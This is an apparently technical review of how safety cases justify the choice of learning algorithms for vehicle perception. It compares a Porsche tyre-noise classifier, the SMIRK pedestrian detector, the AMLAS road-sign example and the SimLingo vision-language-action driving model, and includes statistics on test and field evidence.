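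The model's error on ordinary test points was 1.80%, almost four times as high. If those points were a random sample of the inputs in use, the test error would be an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, so the gap needs an explanation. One possible cause is that Dong and colleagues label cells that contain no data by a majority vote of the model's own answers, so a cell where the model is consistently wrong counts as correct. They acknowledge that it is a strong assumption to treat the majority answer as right when a model performs very badly.

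The stated precision is doubtful too. The paper reports an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate. Its formula gives this bound only if 0.000004, listed as the variance, is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound is about 0.88%.

Images have too many dimensions to divide into cells, so Dong and colleagues compressed them to a few features and examined only a sample of small regions around known images. The results can still help compare learning algorithms. The team trained models with and without adversarial training, which adds crafted disturbances to the training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but improved the reliability estimate.

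The same method reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 on a small wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, including stop signs. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness. Their estimate also assumes that disturbances within a region are uniformly random, but those caused by fog and faded paint are not. A team should therefore hesitate to choose an algorithm with twice the test error just because it does better on this estimate.

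The approach also evaluates a finished model regardless of which algorithm produced it. It could supply a prior for that model but not for the next one. The results of earlier training runs are more relevant to a claim about the algorithm.

### Is the prior only an opinion?

A sceptical reviewer could say that the team chose 90% to shorten the test. Both groups of advocates accept a role for expert judgement. Bishop and colleagues expect it to remain important in such arguments, and Zhao and colleagues concede that it seems inevitable when linking most development activities to an error rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because the available methods didn't produce results that deserved confidence.

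The conservative method at least limits the opinion to one or two visible numbers. A reviewer who thinks 50% is more realistic than 90% can look up the consequence, which is 3,270 encounters instead of 830. The team can also base the number on records. If 18 of its last 20 training runs produced a good model, 90% is a rough estimate from data. The team should write the number down before the test. Over several projects, a reviewer can then check whether statements made with 90% confidence were true about nine times in ten.

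Good records take a lot of data to establish, however. To show that one earlier model misses at most 1 sign in 10,000, the team needs 29,956 encounters without a miss, ten times as many as in the test it wants to shorten. The effort is worthwhile only if the team can use the same recordings to evaluate many training runs. For a single model with a limit of 1 in 1,000, driving the extra 22,000 kilometres is probably easier than defending the prior.

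The prior would be most useful when the limit is too strict to test, but the objection is also strongest in that case. Suppose the limit is 1 miss in a million encounters and the team is 90% confident that its model misses at most 1 in 10 million. After 2,995 encounters without a miss, the guaranteed probability of meeting the limit rises from 90% to 90.02%. Almost all of that confidence comes from the prior, so a reviewer who doubted the 90% before the test has no reason to accept it afterwards.

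## How published assurance cases justify their algorithms

Companies rarely publish the assurance case for a learned component, partly because they fear liability. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) report that their industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest they were liable for the system. Most published cases therefore come from research projects, and many contain little explanation of why the team chose its algorithm. One of the fullest arguments for a particular algorithm concerns a classifier of sounds, not images.

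### A classifier that listens to tyres

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the car maker Porsche describe a component that recognises dry roads. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, and a classifier labels the road "dry" or "not dry". The car uses this label to adjust its suspension or spoiler, for example.

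An earlier version of the classifier needed only ordinary quality management, because the chassis software limited how far the car relied on it. The engineers wanted to loosen those limits to get more benefit from the classifier, which created a safety requirement that it must not report "dry" when the road is not dry. The requirement is rated ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four integrity levels in ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Reporting a dry road as wet is harmless, because the car only behaves more cautiously than it needs to.

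The team used a prototype method called AGLVQ (adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation). During training:

1. The algorithm turns each recording into features, which are numbers that describe the sound.
2. It creates prototypes for "dry" and "not dry" that lie as far apart as possible.
3. A threshold sets how far a sound may lie from the dry prototype and still count as dry.
4. The algorithm fits a polynomial that shifts the dry prototype to suit the current situation.

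In the moving car:

5. The classifier computes the same features for the new sound.
6. The polynomial shifts the dry prototype.
7. The classifier measures the straight-line distance between the sound and the shifted prototype. It reports "dry" if the distance is within the threshold and "not dry" otherwise.

Suppose there are two features, the dry prototype is at (2, 5) and the threshold is 1.5. A sound at (3.2, 6.6) is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0 away, so the classifier outputs "not dry". But if dry roads sound different at high speed, the polynomial might move the prototype to (2.6, 5.8). The same sound is then 1.0 away, so the classifier outputs "dry".

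### What the team gained from AGLVQ

The prototypes have the same form as the processed recordings, so engineers could check whether the dry prototype resembled a recording of a dry road. They could also analyse the polynomial to see which sounds would be classified as dry. Burton and colleagues report that this uncovered potential error patterns.

They also claim that small changes in the features can't cause drastic changes in the output, as they can in a neural network. Simple geometry supports this. If d is the distance between two points and p is the prototype, then for any two sounds x and x′

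|d(x′, p) − d(x, p)| ≤ d(x′, x)

A sound that moves by 0.1 can therefore get at most 0.1 closer to the prototype. The answer can still flip, but only for sounds that were already near the threshold. This guarantee doesn't cover the step from recording to features or the shift by the polynomial, so the team has to check separately that those behave smoothly.

Because factors such as tread depth had a gradual effect, the team could leave some dimensions out of its coverage analysis and run significantly fewer field tests. Experts also judged that some combinations of conditions didn't matter. For example, the team tested only the smallest and largest tyre sizes. A gradual effect can still be worst somewhere in the middle, so the experts have to use their knowledge of the physics to rule that out.

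Another advantage is that every sound far from the dry prototype counts as "not dry", which is always the safe answer for this car. Most unfamiliar sounds should therefore get the safe answer, whereas an ordinary softmax classifier has to assign them to one of its known classes. A stop-sign recogniser has no answer that is always safe, because a car that stopped for everything unfamiliar would be dangerous.

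### What AGLVQ left for the data and tests

Burton and colleagues acknowledge that, with a single prototype for dry roads, the algorithm generalises poorly and there is a noticeable trade-off between safety and performance. The polynomial helps, but not enough for completely new types of road surface.

The polynomial also sometimes moves the dry prototype slightly towards the sounds of roads that are not dry. In the invented example, a wet road at (3.5, 6.9) is 2.4 from the original prototype but only 1.4 from the shifted one. The classifier would wrongly report "dry", the error the safety requirement forbids.

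AGLVQ has no proper measure of uncertainty either. The distance to the prototype is a poor substitute because it ignores how the features are related. If two features normally rise and fall together, a sound with both features one unit above the prototype is ordinary, while a sound with one feature a unit above and the other a unit below is unusual, but both sounds are about 1.4 units from it. The team therefore proposed adding uncertainty estimates and a detector for unfamiliar sounds.

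The assurance case has one goal for the algorithm's strengths and another for its weaknesses, with evidence that the countermeasures to those weaknesses work. This is much more informative than a log of only the reasons in favour of the algorithm. Because of the algorithm's known limitations, the case still has to prove two other goals, one about the training data and one about the trained classifier's performance.

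The published evidence for those two goals is thin. Burton and colleagues give no error rates and no numerical limit on wrong "dry" reports. They leave open how detailed the list of operating conditions must be, what statistical performance the classifier should reach and when the team can stop testing. They also used the available test data both to choose thresholds and to validate them. If the same recordings served both purposes, the results will look too good. Burton and colleagues recommend that a qualified third party evaluate the case.

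The team's comparison of AGLVQ with other algorithms is also purely qualitative. A reviewer can see why AGLVQ is easier to inspect than a neural network, but not how much accuracy, if any, the team gave up by choosing it. The team could have measured the difference by training a small network on the same recordings.

Burton and colleagues expect qualitative arguments of this kind to be harder to make for deep neural networks, whose calculations are complex and opaque. Numerical performance targets and rules for data coverage would then matter more. They want future standards to require different measures for different kinds of algorithm.

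### SMIRK, a pedestrian detector built on YOLOv5

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues built it to demonstrate a complete AMLAS safety case and published the code and data. It is designed for rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

A radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. YOLOv5 then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the image resembles the training data by compressing and reconstructing it. A poor reconstruction suggests that it doesn't. The car brakes only if the detection passes this check and a few simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground.

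The team chose YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, because it seemed to offer the best balance between speed and accuracy in experiments published by Ultralytics, the company that develops it. They then confirmed that the model was feasible in their own setup. They kept the default loss function and optimisation method.

This reasoning compares different sizes of one detector, so it doesn't justify choosing YOLOv5 over another model family. The speed requirement doesn't justify the choice of size either, because a larger version might also have met it. The requirement was ten images a second, or 100 milliseconds per image, and in the system tests the median was 22.0 milliseconds and the maximum 51.6. The project held two formal inspections, with reviewers from all its partner organisations, but these covered the requirements and the data rather than the choice of model.

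Borg and colleagues give a clearer reason for the metric they used to pick the best model. By default, YOLOv5 gives 90% of the weight to a score averaged over ten levels of overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The team used only the score at an overlap of 0.5, because a simpler metric is easier to interpret in a safety case. A reviewer can disagree, but the paper states the criterion and the alternative.

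The requirement for 93% accuracy within 80 metres came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests. These checks show that a detector can reach 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough.

The data came from 4,928 simulated scenarios, 616 for each of eight human figures. Three figures appear only in the development data, two only in the internal test data and three only in the verification data, so the detector can't pass by memorising a figure. However, the scenery hardly varies apart from moving clouds, and only scripted objects appear on the road. The team had to add images of a cylinder before the model could tell pedestrians from simple shapes. A real road has far more objects that a detector could mistake for a person.

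Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the model ran the verification tests, with these results:

| Measure | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians per image within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

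The last limit is uncertain because the written requirement allows 1% of runs while the table of results uses 3%, and one of these figures may be a slip. With a limit of 3%, YOLOv5 and the autoencoder together meet all three limits, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets its requirements. With a limit of 1%, neither version meets all three, because YOLOv5 alone produces too many false detections and adding the autoencoder causes too many repeated misses.

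Of the 2,762 misses that the autoencoder added, all within 50 metres, 2,546 (92%) involved the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. The development data contained no construction worker, so the autoencoder probably rejected him because of his clothing. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it. The car still braked in the four basic driving scenarios with the construction worker, so the problem may occur only in some positions. But a monitor that makes the car more likely to ignore road workers needs its own safety argument.

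In the system tests, SMIRK drove through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and a slightly randomised copy of each, and it braked every time. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 basic scenarios, and in the other two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. If these 50 drives were a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence that the car fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of cases. But the team chose them to cover combinations of conditions, so the tests support a weaker claim than that.

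SMIRK's results show that a small YOLOv5 model works well in a very simple simulated world. They provide little evidence that the model would suit a real road, or that the simulated task needed a deep network. The simulation had only eight figures and one landscape, so a much simpler model might also have passed, and training one would have taken little effort.

### The AMLAS road-sign example

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a hypothetical recogniser of British road signs. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, keep false detections below 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false positive rate would produce a false detection about every three seconds, so the software that receives the detections would have to filter out most of the false ones.

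They then convert the three limits into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. They accept that the team must show that a detector with this score also meets the original limits, which would be difficult because the score averages over many thresholds.

They select a model type "successfully demonstrated in a similar context", choosing YOLO because developers have used it for perception in autonomous driving. They tell the team to record YOLO's known issues and benefits in the development log. They acknowledge that object detectors generalise poorly in open environments such as public roads. Their remedy is to add training techniques such as mix-up, which blends pairs of training images, and to record how much each one helps. If a team combines techniques in a new way, it has to show that they still work together.

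Paterson and colleagues present the argument only as a worked example, so it doesn't need real evidence. But other teams copy worked examples. SMIRK's 93% started as an illustrative number in AMLAS, and "it worked in a similar context" could become the standard reason for choosing YOLO in the same way.

### Aviation and the system around the network

In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues use a deep neural network to detect and classify airport signs. Their earlier system was designed for assurance level D, which applies to software whose failure has minor effects. To reach the stricter level C, they use two redundant and dissimilar networks.

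The second network helps contain the first one's errors if the two rarely miss the same signs. Adding it doesn't justify the choice of either network, so a team that takes this approach has to justify two algorithms, although each may have a looser error limit than a single network would.

The safety argument for Pai's taxiing aircraft also relies on the rest of the system. The confirmation software and the pilots loosen the limit on the network's error rate so much that many algorithms would probably meet it, which makes the choice between them matter less.

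Paterson and colleagues mention two more aerospace examples. Denney and Pai proposed an assurance framework for autonomous taxiing with deep convolutional networks, in which monitors track the system's performance and trigger recovery measures. Hawkins and colleagues applied all of AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, with an argument centred on the hazards of missing a real emergency and reporting a false one.

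### The argument from precedent

The road-sign example relies on precedent when it selects YOLO, and SMIRK partly does so when it relies on the supplier's experiments. Both infer that an algorithm will work in a new system because it worked in an earlier one. This can be good evidence if the two systems are similar in the ways that affect errors. For the fictional car, a precedent for YOLO could fail in several ways:

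| What has to be similar | How the precedent could fail |
|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | The earlier team used another version of YOLO, larger images or different pretrained weights |
| Task | The earlier detector looked for cars, which are much larger in the image than distant stop signs |
| Operating conditions | The earlier car drove only in a dry climate |
| Requirement | A driver was watching, so 5 misses in 100 were acceptable |
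| Rest of the system | A lidar caught most of the camera's misses |

The name "YOLO" is too vague for this comparison. Borg and colleagues note that YOLO has several versions, each offering different model architectures that balance speed and accuracy differently. A precedent for using one version may therefore do little to justify using another.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes arguments by comparison and evidence from operation in its classification of safety cases. It also points out two problems that apply to precedents. Developers often compare a new AI system with an existing human or automated one that nobody formally certified, so a new system that is no worse may still be unsafe. A supplier that controls the model can also change it after the team has finished its safety case, and the record of use then covers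 an earlier model than the one in the car.

A record of use also needs to count the failures that the safety limit covers, over enough distance to support that limit. The fictional car's limit allows one crash caused by a missed stop sign in 10 million kilometres. Suppose a fleet with the same recogniser has driven that far without such a crash. A fleet exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of recording none, and a fleet that misses twice as many signs as allowed would still have a 14% chance. Supporting the limit at 95% confidence would take about 30 million kilometres without such a crash.

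Misses are 1,000 times as common as crashes, so the fleet's owner could get the same confidence from about 30,000 kilometres of driving by reviewing 2,995 randomly chosen encounters and finding no misses. A useful record therefore includes the number of encounters, the number of misses, how reviewers found them, and which model version was running.

Even this would be evidence about only one trained model. To support the claim that the learning algorithm is suitable, a team needs to know how often it produced an acceptable model in similar projects, including those that failed. Researchers and companies have little reason to publish their failures.

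Popularity is much weaker evidence than such a record. Developers may choose YOLO because it is fast, free to download and easy to train, and none of these qualities depends on how many stop signs it misses. Suppose 60% of suitable algorithms and 50% of unsuitable ones are popular. A team that was 50% confident in an algorithm should be only 55% confident after learning that it is popular.

Past use of an algorithm is often more useful for finding out how it fails than for showing that it rarely does. If thousands of people use an algorithm, someone has probably documented many of its typical failures, and a team can test for them. Burton and colleagues used their own experience in a similar way, drawing on the development and tests of the earlier tyre-noise classifier to identify conditions that could make the new one wrongly report "dry".

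### Vision-language-action models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and written instructions into driving actions. One of them, SimLingo, runs in the driving simulator CARLA and uses a camera as its only sensor. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) develops two argument patterns for such systems and applies them to SimLingo. One pattern supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions, such as to reverse when someone is behind the car, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones.

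Neither pattern, as Yu and colleagues describe them, includes an argument for the choice of model. Their procedure for building a safety case starts with an existing driving system, so the model has already been chosen. They plan to add patterns for other topics, including robustness, uncertainty and explainability, but don't mention one for choosing the model.

This omission is serious for this type of model because the choice creates the hazard. The car can obey a dangerous written instruction only because its model takes written instructions. A team that chooses a vision-language-action model should explain why its benefits outweigh this new risk, and why a separate recogniser and planner would not be enough. Yu and colleagues cite good results for such models on the CARLA leaderboard, which show potential but don't replace a comparison against the car's own safety requirements.

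The goal of accepting safe instructions also depends partly on the simulator. Yu and colleagues justify it by saying that the car must reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. On a real road, they would need a reason based on harm, such as the risk that ignoring an instruction to stop could injure someone.

Their method of finding evidence is also one-sided, because it searches the system's documents only for suitable support for each goal at the bottom of the argument. A reviewer should also search for evidence against each goal, such as a test in which SimLingo obeyed a dangerous instruction.

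The requirement for object recognition is harder to state for a vision-language-action model. The fictional car has a recogniser with its own limit on missed signs, and other software decides when to brake. A vision-language-action model does both, so a tester may see only that the car failed to stop. SimLingo can comment on its driving, but the team would have to show that the comments reflect what determined the action.

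### The cases against the six premises

The table compares the evidence for each premise in the four cases that come from road vehicles:

| Premise | Tyre noise (AGLVQ) | SMIRK (YOLOv5s) | Road-sign example (YOLO) | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid requirement | Comes from a hazard analysis, but has no published error limit | Has numerical limits, one of them taken from an AMLAS example | Has illustrative numerical limits | Safety goals come from a hazard analysis |
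| Algorithm can learn the task | Dry and wet roads sound different, but there are no published error rates | Good test results in a simple simulator | Earlier use of YOLO in autonomous driving | Good leaderboard results for this type of model |
| Data fit the algorithm | Systematic list of conditions, with the necessary detail left open | Broad range of pedestrian movements, but little variety in scenery | Detailed data requirements that don't depend on YOLO | Not covered by the two patterns |
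| Errors known and contained | Weaknesses listed with countermeasures, and "not dry" is a safe answer | Known errors logged, but the autoencoder adds misses | Suggested tests in fog and other difficult conditions | Covers the response to dangerous instructions |
| Inspection and monitoring | Readable prototypes, with run-time monitoring only proposed | Run-time check for unfamiliar images, but the detector is opaque | Monitoring planned for after deployment | Comments on its driving in words |
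| Sound selection and testing | Structured tests and field tests, but no measured comparison with other algorithms | Independent verification, but a comparison only between sizes of YOLOv5 | Many candidates, all of one model type | Starts from a finished model |
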